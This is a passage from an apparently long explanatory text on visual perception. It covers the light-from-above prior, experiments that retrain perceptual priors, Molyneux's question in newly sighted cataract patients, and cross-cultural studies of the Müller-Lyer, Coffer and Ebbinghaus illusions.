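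Part of the difference may also arise in the eye. According to Wallisch, *Blue-Black or White-Gold?* found that people with denser macular pigment, a yellow layer over the centre of the retina that absorbs blue light, were more likely to see white and gold. Wallisch calls the effect modest and doubts it could explain the whole range of reports.

### Measuring the light-from-above prior

Experimenters turn a shaded picture through many angles and record how often people see a bump at each one. This locates the preferred direction of light more exactly than turning the disc upside down. Croydon, Karaminis and colleagues (2017) made the method into a game in *The light-from-above prior is intact in autistic children*. Children saw seven hexagons with shaded edges and helped a cartoon bee decide whether the middle one was a hollow that needed filling with honey. The picture appeared at 24 orientations,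 five times each.

The researchers then fitted a curve to each child's answers:

P(bump) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)), where f = a + b cos θ + c sin θ

Here θ is the orientation of the picture, with 0 meaning that the shading fits a bump lit from directly above. The constant a measures any general bias towards bumps, and b and c measure how the answers depend on orientation. The assumed light direction is the angle at which bump answers are most frequent, which is the arctangent of c / b.

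Suppose a child has a = 0, b = 3 and c = −0.7. The child then assumes the light is at arctan(−0.7 / 3), or about 13 degrees to the left of vertical. At that orientation the child should report a bump about 96% of the time, and at the opposite orientation about 4%. A child with a weaker assumption would have values of b and c closer to zero and a flatter curve, but could assume the same light direction.

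The average offset was 12.5 degrees to the left for 18 typically developing children aged 7 to 14, 12.7 degrees for 18 autistic children and 12.1 degrees for 15 adults. Croydon and colleagues tested the idea that autistic people rely less on priors, and found no sign of it here.

Sun and Perona (1998), in *Where is the sun?*, drew attention to the leftward offset and found the same preference in works of art spanning two thousand years. They also reported a strong correlation with handedness. Koizumi, Ito and colleagues (2018), in *Assumed Lighting Direction in the Interpretation of Cast Shadows*, list average offsets of about 8 to 30 degrees from other experiments. *Where is the light?* reports that each observer has a different distribution of expectations about the light's direction, which gives some weight to every direction and peaks above and to the left.

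Nobody has a well-supported explanation for the leftward offset. Sun and Perona's result suggested that right-handed people prefer light from the left because it keeps the shadow of the writing hand off the paper, but several later experiments found no effect of handedness. *Native reading direction influences lateral biases in the perception of shape from shading* (Smith, Szelest and colleagues, 2014) found that people who read from right to left did not have the leftward bias in a search task. The offset is hard to explain if the prior simply copies the environment, because the sun is no more often on a person's left than on their right.

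### What moves the assumed light

In the assumption that light comes from above, "above" could mean away from the ground or towards the top of the head. Barnett-Cowan, Ernst and Bülthoff (2018), in *Gravity-dependent change in the 'light-from-above' prior*, strapped seven men into a seat on a robot arm, tilted them sideways to twelve angles, including upside down, and asked them at each angle whether they saw a bump or a dent. The assumed light direction mostly turned with the head rather than staying fixed relative to gravity, and remained between 20 and 32 degrees to the left of the top of the head. Readers can check this by looking at the disc with their head upside down.

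The remaining shifts did depend on gravity. The eyes roll slightly in their sockets when the head tilts, but this explained only part of the pattern. A model that added signals from the balance organs of the inner ear fitted much better, although it had two adjustable numbers and was fitted to averages from seven people, so it needs confirmation. Koizumi and colleagues found a similar preference when people judged which shadow belonged to which disc. Whether sitting up or lying down, people favoured the shadow nearer their feet, as if the light came from the direction of their head.

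A real lamp can also override the assumption that light comes from above. Proulx (2014), in *The perception of shape from shading in a new light*, showed people printed discs in a dark room. With a light overhead, all five observers judged every disc as if the light came from above. With a lamp below the page, 14 other observers did so for only 48% of the discs on average. For a third group of nine, a board between the lamp and the page kept direct light off the paper, and the figure was 35%. People therefore seem to have used their knowledge of where the lamp was, rather than the light it cast on the paper, though the groups were small and some people ignored the lamp.

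Proulx takes the result as evidence against a hard-wired assumption. On a Bayesian reading, though, the lamp is evidence about the light. Like touch in the disc example, it can reverse the viewer's conclusion without changing the prior, and it could do so just as easily if the assumption were inborn as if it were learned. This explanation does not cover training that shifts the prior itself.

### One assumption about light or several

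If people hold a single belief about where light comes from, they should use it for every task. Kobayashi, Zavagno and Morikawa (2021) tested this with two tasks in *Distinct processes of lighting priors for lightness and 3-D shape perception*. One used the shaded hexagons. In the other, people saw two copies of a grey surface, one rotated by 180 degrees, and said which looked darker. A surface facing upwards usually looks slightly darker than the same surface facing downwards, as if the viewer had allowed for stronger light from overhead.

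When judging shape, 20 Japanese speakers assumed that light came from 22 degrees left of overhead, and 20 speakers of mostly European languages assumed 15 degrees left. When judging lightness, both groups assumed that it came from almost directly overhead, 1.4 degrees left for the Japanese speakers and 1.1 degrees right for the others. A person with a large offset in one task did not reliably have one in the other. Kobayashi and colleagues concluded that the visual system uses separate priors for shape and lightness.

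Wendy Adams reached the opposite conclusion in 2007, after finding that people's assumed light directions were correlated across tasks involving visual search, shape and surface shade. Kobayashi and colleagues reply that Adams's surface task also required people to judge whether an object was convex, so all three tasks may have measured the same thing. Their own study tested twenty people, too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and the average for lightness might differ because something besides a lighting assumption makes upward-facing surfaces look darker. They accept that simple features of the image may contribute. For now, it is safer to describe the light people assume in a particular task than to claim that one assumption governs all of vision.

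### The hollow face

Most people who look at the hollow side of a mask from a few steps away see an ordinary face with the nose pointing towards them. When the hollow side is lit from above, its shading matches that of a normal face lit from below. Viewers see the normal face rather than a hollow one, even though light from below is unusual. The psychologist Richard Gregory regarded this illusion as some of the best evidence that perception is a guess about the world.

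The hollow-mask illusion depends on an assumption about the shape of objects, which can override the assumption that light comes from above. In an experiment that Proulx describes, people saw the hollow mask as a normal face lit from below, yet at the same time judged shaded discs as if they were lit from above. They were not assuming consistent lighting for everything in view. The illusion alone does not show how specific the assumption about shape is. People might expect faces in particular to bulge outwards, apply a general preference for convex shapes, or do both.

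### Illusions that survive knowing better

Readers who have covered the board and confirmed that A and B match will still see B as lighter when they remove the cover. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor made this persistence central to *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). One of his favourite examples was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines with different arrowheads look unequal even to someone who has measured them. Fodor argued that perceptual systems work from their own restricted store of information and cannot use everything a person believes, a property called informational encapsulation. This would make perception fast and stop people from seeing only what they expect or hope to see.

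The evidence supports the view that perception is isolated from some of what a person knows, but not all of it. In Proulx's experiment, a hidden lamp affected what people saw. In an earlier experiment by Kevin Berbaum and colleagues, mirrors made light on a muffin tin seem to come from above when it came from below. People saw the tin's shape according to where they remembered the light being, and sticks that cast shadows in the true direction did not change this. Perception seems able to use some information about a scene while remaining unaffected by an explicit statement that two squares are equal.

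The dress is a harder case for Fodor's view. Very few people can switch between the two versions at will, which fits his view. But Wallisch found that the minority who said they had known the real colours when they first saw the photograph were more likely to see blue and black, and most people whose perception later changed moved towards the real colours. Belief might have affected the colours people saw, or people who saw blue and black might have been more inclined to remember that they already knew. The survey cannot separate these possibilities because it asked people afterwards about both what they had seen and what they had known.

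Showing that a process is isolated from belief also reveals little about whether it is innate, because learned processes can be just as hard to override. A fluent reader who sees the word "red" in green ink cannot help reading it, even when told to attend only to the ink. Fodor thought perceptual modules were largely innate, but that claim needs separate evidence.

### A challenge from new illusions

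All of this supposes that assumptions change what people see. Linton (2025), in *Five Illusions Challenge Our Understanding of Visual Experience*, argues that they change only what people think about what they see. On this view, visual experience consists of colour as the retina registers it and depth from the difference between the two eyes' images. Priors and constancies affect only how people later interpret that experience.

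Linton's main test places poles inside the hollow of a mask. If viewers really saw the face bulging outwards, they would see no space for the poles to occupy. Linton reports that people see the true depth between the poles and the face, even though the face still seems to move in the way that makes the illusion convincing. Another demonstration changes the surroundings of a grey patch. This changes how viewers interpret the patch but, according to Linton, not the shade they see.

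The paper offers demonstrations for readers to try but no measurements from groups of viewers, and people may well disagree about whether the patch changes. Linton's theory also has to explain why the checker shadow illusion persists in people who know that the squares are equal. If B's lightness were a matter of understanding, that knowledge might be expected to remove the difference. Linton could answer that some thinking is as automatic as seeing, but then the line between the two becomes difficult to test. Either way, people's answers depend on assumptions about light and objects, and Linton's argument concerns the stage at which those assumptions act.

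### Adults and their history

By the age of twenty, a person has spent around 100,000 hours looking at the world, and in nearly all of them light came from above, shadows were soft and faces were convex. That is ample time to learn every assumption these experiments reveal.

Evidence that adults hold an assumption does not show that it is inborn. An illusions column in Scientific American describes two rows of discs with opposite shading. Viewers who see the top row as eggs lit from one side see the bottom row as cavities, and vice versa. The column concludes that the brain has a "built-in supposition" that one light source illuminates the whole picture, which it says makes sense because people evolved on a planet with one sun. But people also grow up on a planet with one sun, so they could have learned the assumption.

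Comparing species does not settle whether the assumption that light comes from above is built in or learned, either. Proulx cites work in which chimpanzees, unlike humans, got a stronger impression of depth from shaded discs when the shading ran sideways. Both species live under the same sun, so the sun's position alone does not determine the assumption, but they differ in both their genes and their daily surroundings. To separate these influences, researchers have raised chickens in cages lit from below, which they could not do with children.

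## People whose visual experience changes

Researchers can change what an adult sees for a few hours and test whether the adult's assumptions change too. They can also study people who gain sight years after birth and so have very little visual experience.

### Training people to expect light from the side

Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004), in *Re-learning the light source prior*, first had people judge shaded discs by eye to find the light direction each person assumed. The same people then practised on discs they could also touch. The experimenters gave each disc the felt shape that its shading would imply if the light were 30 degrees to one side of that person's starting direction, so some discs that had looked hollow now felt like bumps. When people went back to judging by eye alone, their assumed light direction had moved towards the trained side.

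Unlike in the earlier disc example, the change carried over to discs that people had not touched, as expected if the prior had changed. It also carried over to a task nobody had practised, judging the lightness of a folded card, so people had not simply memorised which discs were bumps. This transfer fits a single lighting prior better than the separate priors that Kobayashi and colleagues proposed, although training could have shifted two priors at once.

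Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010), in *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, studied what makes the training work. Their 32 observers looked into a mirror that showed four computer-drawn discs. In two of the three groups, a motorised arm attached to the observer's finger pushed back wherever the surface of a disc was supposed to be. After exploring all four discs, the observer saw one alone, said whether it was a bump or a dent, and then touched it to check.

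Eleven people had only touch to correct them. Another eleven also saw the discs in stereo, with a slightly different view for each eye, so they could see the true shapes from the start. The stereo group learned less despite having more information. By the first test, people in the touch-only group had changed where they assumed the light came from, but the stereo group showed no reliable change until the last test on the second day.

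One explanation is that people learn best when vision conflicts with another sense, and the stereo view had removed that conflict. To test this, Adams and colleagues had ten more people follow a moving green dot without any touch. Each disc appeared in stereo only while the dot was on it, on a schedule copied from the finger movements of someone in the touch-only group. These people learned as much as the touch-only group. The researchers concluded that people learn when they first see a shape wrongly and then have to revise it, and called this the "oops" factor.

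This qualifies the philosopher George Berkeley's 1709 claim that touch teaches vision. Vision can correct itself if better evidence comes later. But in daily life, people usually see an object before they pick it up, so touch is well suited to revealing visual mistakes.

### A new prior or an extra one

Fourteen of the observers who trained for two days returned for tests during the following week. Most of these tests still showed a shift, even though the observers had spent the week under ordinary, mostly overhead light. If they had only one lighting prior and the training had changed it, the ordinary light should have begun to reverse the change. Adams and colleagues suggest that the observers had instead learned a prior for the laboratory and kept their usual one for everywhere else.

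Kerrigan (2012), in *Combining Cues and Recalibrating Priors for Accurate Perception*, tested whether people could hold two priors at once. Twenty-six people touched discs that appeared in either red or green light. Under red light, the discs felt as each person's existing assumption about the light's direction predicted. Under green light, they felt as if the light had moved 30 degrees to one side. The assumed light stayed roughly overhead for red discs and moved by 10 degrees for green ones, whereas a person who ignored the colour might have learned a compromise between the two directions. People learned more efficiently when red and green trials were mixed than when they came in separate blocks.

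A rough calculation also suggests that the training did not simply add to a lifelong average. Kerrigan's participants trained for 3 to 4.5 hours. If the prior were a plain average over 100,000 hours of visual experience, 4.5 hours of light from 30 degrees to the side would shift it by 30 × 4.5 / 100,000, or about a thousandth of a degree. The actual shift was several thousand times larger. Giving recent experience enormous weight could produce such a shift, but then a week of ordinary light should have erased the effect in the 2010 experiment. A separate estimate for each setting explains both why participants learned so quickly and why the effect lasted.

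Other experiments also suggest that the old assumption persists. Champion and Adams (2007), in *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior*, gave people similar training with touch and then tested them on two tasks. The training shifted the light direction people assumed when they judged shapes, but not when they searched a display for the odd disc out. It did weaken their preference for convex shapes in the search task, so learning could affect that task. The visual system may still use the original assumed light direction for fast, automatic processing even when slower judgements have adjusted.

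People can also acquire lighting assumptions for a new scene quickly. In *Learning to Use Illumination Gradients as an Unambiguous Cue*, Harding, Harris and Bloj (2012) showed people the shading on a folded card through a narrow tube that hid its edges. The card was folded either towards the viewer, like a roof, or away, like the corner of a room. None of the four people given only verbal instructions could reliably tell the two apart. Four of six others could after watching a short video of the card with its outline visible.

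Those four might have memorised which shading went with which shape. To test this, Harding and colleagues showed another four people a video with the wrong shading on each shape. Anyone relying on memory should have given reversed answers, but only one person did. The other three answered correctly, apparently because they had learned something from the video about the lamp and the card that they could apply. The groups were very small, so the result is suggestive at best.

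*Visual Effects of Haptic Feedback Are Large but Local* reports that feeling a surface changed how people saw its slant, but only briefly and only near where they touched it. People probably gave touch more weight while it was available, rather than revising their visual assumptions. Experiments that test people only while they are touching the objects cannot distinguish these two possibilities.

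Seriès and Seitz distinguish structural expectations, which are defaults that apply to almost everything a person sees, from contextual ones, which apply in a particular setting and can override the default there. The trained light direction is contextual in this scheme. They suspect that a contextual expectation could become structural after many thousands of trials, as when British pedestrians abroad keep looking the wrong way before crossing the road, but nobody has trained the light prior for long enough to test this.

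### Training people to expect fast motion

The preference for slow motion can also change, even without correction from touch. Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès (*Changing expectations about speed alters perceived motion direction*, 2011) showed twelve people faint parallel lines that moved either at right angles to their length or 40 degrees away from that direction. The lines sloped so that one motion went slightly upwards and the other slightly downwards, and the participants reported which they saw.

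When the ends of the lines are hard to see, the aperture problem makes the two motions easy to confuse. Lines moving obliquely at 4 degrees of visual angle per second can look like lines moving at right angles to themselves at about 3.1 degrees per second, while lines moving at right angles to themselves at 4 degrees per second can look like lines moving obliquely at about 5.2. A viewer who expects slow motion should therefore mistake oblique motion for right-angled motion more often than the reverse, and people did so at the start of the experiment.

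Everyone completed 1,152 trials a day for five days. Half trained on lines moving at 4 degrees per second and half on lines moving at 8, and all of them took the tests at 4. No one told them whether their answers were right. In the group that trained on slow lines, the mistake stayed about as common from day to day. In the other group, it became rarer, and after about three days people were making the opposite mistake, seeing oblique motion where there was none.

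The researchers fitted a version of the model by Weiss and colleagues in which the centre of the speed prior could move. The centre moved from 0 to 6.2 degrees per second in the fast group but only to 0.63 in the slow group. The reversed mistake is better evidence than this fit, because it appears in the raw answers, whereas the version of the model they plotted had ten adjustable numbers and described averages from six people per group. The mistake was not just a habit of pressing the "down" key, because that habit should also have appeared in the fast training trials, where people continued to favour motion at right angles to the lines.

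Sotiropoulos (2016), in the thesis *Acquisition and influence of expectations about visual speed*, found that the changed expectation lasted at least a week and carried over to lines at other orientations. It seemed to apply only to similar displays, and people may fall back on a default prior when the display is different enough. Sotiropoulos also compared keen video game players, who see a lot of fast motion, with non-players. Speed priors differed less between these two groups than between men and women. If the prior reflected everything a person sees, years of fast games should have changed it more, but players may keep a separate expectation for the screen.

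Colour led people to learn two separate lighting priors in Kerrigan's work, but it does not always lead them to learn separate expectations about motion. Seriès and Seitz describe an experiment with red and green moving dots. Dots of one colour usually moved in either of two directions, and dots of the other colour moved in all directions equally often. People came to expect the two common directions for both colours. Separate expectations formed only when each colour had its own common directions, and then only in some people. The visual system seems to form one expectation for similar things unless there is clear evidence for two.

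These experiments show that the priors can change in adulthood, but an inborn prior could change too. The psychologist Brian Scholl has proposed that innate priors have default values that experience updates. To learn about these defaults, researchers need to study people with as little visual experience as possible.

### Molyneux's question

In 1688 the Irish scientist William Molyneux sent John Locke a puzzle. Suppose a man born blind has learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch. If he gained his sight, could he tell which was which by sight alone? Molyneux and Locke both answered no, because the man had never had the chance to learn how the shapes he knew by touch would look. Berkeley agreed, since he thought sight and touch had no ideas in common. Leibniz answered yes, provided the man was told that the two objects were a cube and a sphere. He could then reason that the shape with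 corners must be the cube.

For a long time the best evidence came from single patients. In 1728 the English surgeon William Cheselden described a boy of about thirteen who, after a cataract operation, could not recognise objects by shape. A cataract is a clouding of the lens, and a child born with dense cataracts in both eyes can see light but no patterns. Surgeons in rich countries now remove such cataracts in infancy. In India many children have gone without treatment for years, and the neuroscientist Pawan Sinha set up Project Prakash there to provide surgery and study how the children learn to see.

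In 2011, Richard Held, Sinha and colleagues tested Molyneux's question on five of these patients, aged 8 to 17, within 48 hours of surgery. They used 20 pairs of shapes resembling toy building blocks instead of cubes and spheres. The shapes were large enough for the patients to see with their still blurry vision. Each patient examined one shape and then picked it out from a pair.

Patients were right 98% of the time when they felt both the first shape and the pair, and 92% of the time when they saw both, so they could see the shapes well enough to tell them apart. When they felt the first shape and then had to find it by sight, they scored 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This supports Locke's answer. But when the researchers retested three of the patients, their scores had risen sharply, in some cases within days, without any training on the task.

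The philosopher John Schwenkler objected that the patients could have scored 92% without seeing solid shapes. The first object and its match looked alike, so a patient could have matched them as flat patterns, which would not be enough to match a felt shape to a seen one. On this account the patients failed to match touch to sight because they could not yet see shape in depth, which leaves open whether the two senses share a common idea of shape. Schwenkler suggested repeating the test with patients who could move around the objects. The original patients' quick improvement fits both accounts, and in either case a few days is a short time to learn a link between two senses from nothing.

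### Illusions at first sight

In 2015, Tapan Gandhi, Sinha and colleagues reported that nine children aged 8 to 16, tested soon after cataract surgery, were susceptible to two illusions of length, the Müller-Lyer arrowhead illusion and the Ponzo illusion. In the Ponzo illusion, two equal bars lie across a pair of converging lines, and the bar nearer the point where the lines would meet looks longer.

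Children who had never seen a road recede were still susceptible to the Ponzo illusion, which counts strongly against the view that people need years of visual experience to acquire it. According to a popular explanation, the illusion arises because people have learned that converging lines, such as the edges of a road, recede into the distance. The upper bar then seems farther away, and a farther bar that casts an equally long image must be longer. On this explanation, the children should have been immune.

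Children could misjudge the bars without being born with an assumption about perspective. Early cells in the visual system blur and compare nearby lines, and this built-in wiring might produce the illusion without any estimate of distance. The Müller-Lyer illusion is harder to explain because blind people also experience it when they feel raised lines with their fingers. Researchers also dispute whether people in all cultures see it.

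Children who gain sight late do much worse on tasks that depend on assumptions about light and depth. Ayelet McKyton, Ehud Zohary and colleagues (2015) studied young people in Ethiopia who had surgery for early cataracts years after birth. The participants quickly learned to find the odd item in a display when it differed in colour, size or outline. Most could not find it when it differed only in shading, as a dent among bumps does, or when they had to infer that one shape partly covered another. They improved little on these tasks within a year of surgery.

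Together with Gandhi's result, this suggests that seeing shape from shading requires early visual experience, unlike the two length illusions. But that experience may be needed to keep the ability rather than to learn it, because the brain may begin life able to use shading and lose it after years without seeing patterns.

### Later work on the newly sighted

Face perception can take a long time to recover. In 2017 Gandhi and colleagues reported that newly sighted patients could not at first reliably tell pictures of faces from other patterns, but learned to over the following months. Telling one face from another may be harder to recover. In 2001 Richard Le Grand, Daphne Maurer and colleagues tested people who had been treated for cataracts as babies, after only two to six months without patterned vision. At least nine years after treatment, they were still worse than others at noticing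 changes in the spacing of the eyes and mouth.

When an optical distortion shifts where things appear to be, sighted people soon correct their reaching. Irene Senna, Marc Ernst and colleagues (2022) found that cataract patients adapted poorly just after surgery but improved over years. Blurring the vision of sighted people to match the patients' did not produce the same difficulty. The ability to recalibrate, which the training experiments rely on, may therefore depend on visual experience.

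Marin Vogelsang, Lukas Vogelsang, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found that children treated late recognised objects well in colour photographs but much less well in black and white, while sighted children did almost equally well with both. The researchers propose that babies learn to rely on brightness because their colour vision is poor at first. The late-treated children already had mature colour-sensing cells when they began to see, so they missed this early period of poor colour vision. If so, the order of visual experience matters as well as the amount.

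These patients are therefore poor stand-ins for newborn babies. Their brains are older and have adapted to blindness, and they have years of knowledge from touch and language. Their sight often remains blurred after surgery. The groups studied are small, and families cannot always say exactly how much a child could see in the first months. Success soon after surgery is good evidence that an ability does not need long visual experience. Failure could mean that the ability is learned, that it decayed, or that the child's sight is still too poor for the test.

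Cataracts let through light even when they block every pattern. A child who cannot see a face may still notice that the world is brighter when they look up, and could learn from this where light usually comes from. So even if a newly sighted child saw the shaded disc as a bump on the first day, they might have learned the light-from-above prior through the cataracts.

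## Comparisons between cultures

Few people gain their sight late, but what children grow up seeing varies somewhat from place to place. If an illusion depends on an assumption that people learn from their surroundings, those who grew up in different surroundings should be less susceptible to it. To test this, researchers have shown the same figures to city dwellers and people from remote villages.

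A difference between cultural groups suggests that experience is the cause, but the groups may also differ in their genes, their eyes or how they understood a translated question. Comparing cultures works poorly for studying the effects of overhead light, which every culture shares, and better for things found only in some places, such as buildings with square corners.

### The corners of rooms and buildings

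Researchers have most often compared perception across cultures using a figure that the German sociologist Franz Müller-Lyer published in 1889. It shows two lines of equal length. One has arrowheads whose fins fold back along the line. The other has fins that spread outwards beyond its ends, and it looks longer.

Richard Gregory proposed in 1963 that the visual system interprets the fins in the Müller-Lyer illusion as corners. In the far corner of a room, the edges of the ceiling and floor spread away from the ends of the vertical line where the walls meet, like the spreading fins. On the nearest corner of a building seen from outside, the edges of the roof and base run back from the vertical line like arrowheads. As in the popular account of the Ponzo illusion, the line that seems farther away should then look longer. If edges 4 and 5 metres away cast images of the same size, the farther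 edge is 25% longer. This correction normally produces size constancy, but Gregory thought that the visual system mistakenly applies it to a flat drawing.

Cognition and Culture's *Culture and Perception, part II* (2009) traces the idea to an 1896 paper by Thiéry and notes that the idea does not explain why people see depth in a flat drawing at all. The American researchers Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits answered with what is now called the carpentered-world hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, people who grow up among rectangular rooms and furniture learn that slanted lines in the image usually come from right angles seen in depth. In Bayesian terms, they acquire a strong prior for right angles. Where few things have square corners, people should not acquire this prior, and the illusion should be weak or absent.

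### Early measurements

The British psychologist W. H. R. Rivers took the Müller-Lyer figure to the Torres Strait, between Australia and New Guinea, on a Cambridge expedition in 1898. He asked people on Murray Island to move a sliding panel until the figure's two lines looked equal. According to the 1901 report, every islander saw the illusion, but less strongly than English adults did. Rivers thought the islanders might have focused on the lines differently. The magazine The Psychologist describes the expedition as plagued by methodological and practical problems.

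In 1905 Rivers published results from southern India, obtained with a better instrument. The illusion was weaker in the Toda, who were herders, than in English people, and strongest in the forest-dwelling Urali and Sholaga. Rivers used no statistical tests, but *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone, 2025) reports tests run on his published summaries. Only five of the fifteen comparisons between groups were significant, and three of those compared people who had used different instruments. The other two showed a weaker illusion in Murray Islanders than in English people, and a stronger one in the Urali and Sholaga than in the Toda. The English did not differ reliably from the two forest groups.

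*The Influence of Culture on Visual Perception* (Segall, Campbell and Herskovits, 1966) described a much larger project, in which anthropologists tested nearly 1,900 people, mostly in Africa but also in the Philippines and the United States. Each person saw twelve versions of the Müller-Lyer figure, which varied in how much the two lines differed in length, and said which line was longer. The researchers calculated how much longer the line with arrowheads had to be for a group to be equally likely to choose either line.

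*Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability* (McCauley and Henrich, 2006) summarises results from several cultures. For adults in Evanston, Illinois, the line with arrowheads had to be about 19% longer than the other line for the two to look equal. For adult San hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari Desert, it had to be about 1% longer. The average difference was 0% for Suku children in the Congo and over 20% for children in Evanston.

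McCauley and Henrich also used the children's results to estimate when the differences arise. Across societies, children's scores were closely correlated with adults' scores (r = 0.81), so most of the effect must be in place by about age eleven. In South Africa, many more men than women had left home to work in cities and mines, yet men and women scored about the same, which fits the hypothesis that only early surroundings matter. McCauley and Henrich used these results against Jerry Fodor's argument that perception is isolated from belief, arguing that even if knowledge cannot remove the illusion, growing up in certain surroundings might prevent it.

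The San result became famous in 2010, when Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that psychology relies too heavily on people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies. They described the illusion as "a kind of culturally evolved by-product".

### Evidence that the illusion does not need culture

Amir and Firestone reject this account's claims that experience creates the illusion and that most people in history would not have seen it. They present five kinds of evidence.

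The illusion occurs in many animals. In an experiment by Maria Santacà and Christian Agrillo, guppies learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food. When the lines were equal, the fish chose the one with spreading fins. Researchers have also found the illusion in pigeons, parakeets, horses, capuchin monkeys and bearded dragons, although one study of pet dogs did not find it. Laboratory animals may have lived among right angles too, but the guppies grew up in a transparent tank with gravel and plants. They could have seen only inward corners from inside it, yet both spreading fins and arrowheads misled them.

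The Müller-Lyer illusion also matches regularities in natural scenes. Catherine Howe and Dale Purves used a laser scanner to measure the distance to every point in photographs of grass, trees and gentle slopes. They searched the images for places where the lines of the Müller-Lyer figure would fit and looked up the real size of what was there. Lines with spreading fins tended to come from physically longer things. Adding scenes with buildings did not strengthen this tendency, which counts against even the weaker claim that carpentered surroundings increase the illusion.

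The Müller-Lyer illusion does not require straight lines or angles. It also occurs when semicircles replace the fins and when the figure consists of nine dots. In a version with faces, the distance between two noses looks different when the people face each other than when they face away. Gregory's explanation does not cover these figures, because dots and noses do not resemble the corner of a room.

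People can feel the illusion as well as see it. In a study by Suzuki and Arashida, blindfolded people ran a finger along raised ridges, and the line that felt shorter had to be 30% longer to match the other, compared with 28% by sight. In later work, people who saw a strong illusion also tended to feel a strong one. Gregory's correction for distance cannot apply to touch, because a finger moving along a ridge does not receive a flattened image of a distant corner.

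Finally, people blind from birth experience the illusion by touch, and Gandhi and colleagues found that newly sighted children who had been born blind experience it by sight. Henrich and colleagues objected in 2022 that the study was tiny, that its measure was crude, and that nobody knew how much the children had seen early in life. Amir and Firestone reply that all nine children gave the expected answer, which would happen by chance once in 512 times even if each had answered only one question. They add that some blind participants in one study of touch could not tell light from dark.

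Together these findings make it very unlikely that rooms and buildings create the illusion, but they are weaker evidence about its strength. When a child picks the longer of two equal lines, the choice shows the direction of the error but not its size, so a child with a 2% error and one with a 20% error would give the same answer. An illusion could occur in everyone and still get stronger or weaker with experience.

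### Re-reading the old results

The claim that the strength of the Müller-Lyer illusion varies between cultures rests on comparisons that Amir and Firestone find unreliable. Segall and colleagues had reported some of the problems themselves. Interpreters translated the instructions, and the researchers could not always be sure what people had been told. One tester admitted feeling an urge to ask people to reconsider answers that did not fit expectations.

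Segall and colleagues also excluded people whose answers looked careless, including anyone who chose the line with spreading fins every time. They reasoned that people's answers should vary when the lines were nearly equal, but this rule could also remove the people most prone to the illusion. In some samples they excluded more than half of the participants. McCauley and Henrich list 35 Zulu participants while Amir and Firestone list 100, probably because of these exclusions. When Segall and colleagues counted everyone, the Zulu score was closer to the Western ones.

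The groups' surroundings do not fit the hypothesis well either. In the survey of buildings that accompanied the tests, the Zulu and the San were the only non-Western groups living mainly in round dwellings. The Bété of the Ivory Coast had rectangular houses with rectangular doors and windows but were among the groups least susceptible to the illusion. The Zulu had fewer rectangular buildings than most groups but were slightly more susceptible than average. In a separate study from 1970, rural Xhosa people in South Africa were more susceptible than urban ones.

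Amir and Firestone also point to South African gold miners, who scored near the bottom even though they worked among straight rails and tunnels. This example is less convincing, because McCauley and Henrich argue that only childhood surroundings count, and the miners came from many places.

The San result still fits the carpentered-world hypothesis best. Random guessing would not easily explain it, because people who guess choose either line equally often, which should make the group's answers noisier without shifting the point where the lines seem equal. A different understanding of the question could explain it, for instance if the San participants thought they were being asked to judge the marked line and ignore everything attached to it. Nobody can check this now, and 36 people (46 by Amir and Firestone's count) is a small sample for a claim about most of human history.

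### Circles or rectangles

New evidence from Namibia, mostly from the Himba, supports a larger role for culture. The Himba are semi-nomadic herders whose traditional villages consist of round huts. A team led by Ivan Kroupin showed people the Coffer illusion, a picture by the vision scientist Anthony Norcia. Most Western viewers see rows of sunken rectangular panels. The picture also contains sixteen circles, and Creative Bloq's *This clever optical illusion requires a change of perspective* suggests finding them by looking at the vertical lines between the panels.

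*Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* reports that 97% of participants from the United Kingdom and the United States saw rectangles first or saw only rectangles, while 96% of Himba from traditional villages saw circles first or saw only circles. According to blue News (2025), 81% of the British and American participants saw only rectangles and none saw only circles. Among the villagers, 48% saw only circles and fewer than 2% saw only rectangles. By subtraction, about half of the villagers saw circles first and then rectangles, while 16% of the British and American participants saw rectangles first and then circles.

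Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, compared people in the United Kingdom and United States, a developing Namibian town, and rural Namibian villages. The team used six illusions, according to Rogers (2025) in *Culture literally changes how we see the world*. They report differences in the café wall illusion, in which parallel lines between staggered rows of dark and light tiles seem to slope, and in amodal completion, which means seeing a partly covered shape as continuing behind whatever covers it. *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception* adds the curvature blindness illusion, in which smooth wavy lines can look like zigzags. Rural participants often did not see what was obvious to British and American participants, and vice versa.

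Kroupin and colleagues present these results as an answer to Amir and Firestone, but the two sides mostly discuss different things. Amir and Firestone argue that culture does not create illusions of size. The Coffer picture contains both circles and rectangles, so neither group is mistaken about it. The groups differ in what they notice first, which is compatible with an inborn Müller-Lyer illusion. The café wall results are more of a challenge, because the lines are parallel and people who see them slope are misperceiving them. If village and city viewers differ greatly in how they see the café wall, culture affects at least one geometric illusion.

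### The Ebbinghaus illusion in Himba children

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle looks smaller when large circles surround it and larger when small ones do. In an earlier study, *More Accurate Size Contrast Judgments in the Ebbinghaus Illusion*, de Fockert, Davidoff and colleagues found that the illusion was weaker in Himba than in English participants, so the Himba judged the sizes more accurately.

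Bremner, Doherty and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of visual context effects*, traced this difference through childhood. They first tested fifty Himba children aged about 3 to 10. The Himba do not usually keep birth records, so the researchers estimated ages partly by asking younger children to reach over their heads and touch the opposite ear. On each trial a child chose the larger of two orange circles. One was always 100 pixels wide, and the other differed from it by 2 to 18 pixels. Usually the surrounding grey circles made the larger orange circle look smaller. In a few trials they made it look larger, which exposed any child who was simply choosing the side with the larger grey circles.

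British children showed a clear illusion from the age of 7 or 8, while Himba children in traditional villages showed none until 9 or 10. The gap then stayed about the same into adulthood. Growing up in Opuwo, the nearest town, affected the illusion throughout childhood and adulthood. Comparing the town with the villages is more informative than comparing Namibia with Britain, since the town and village children share a region and some share an ethnic group.

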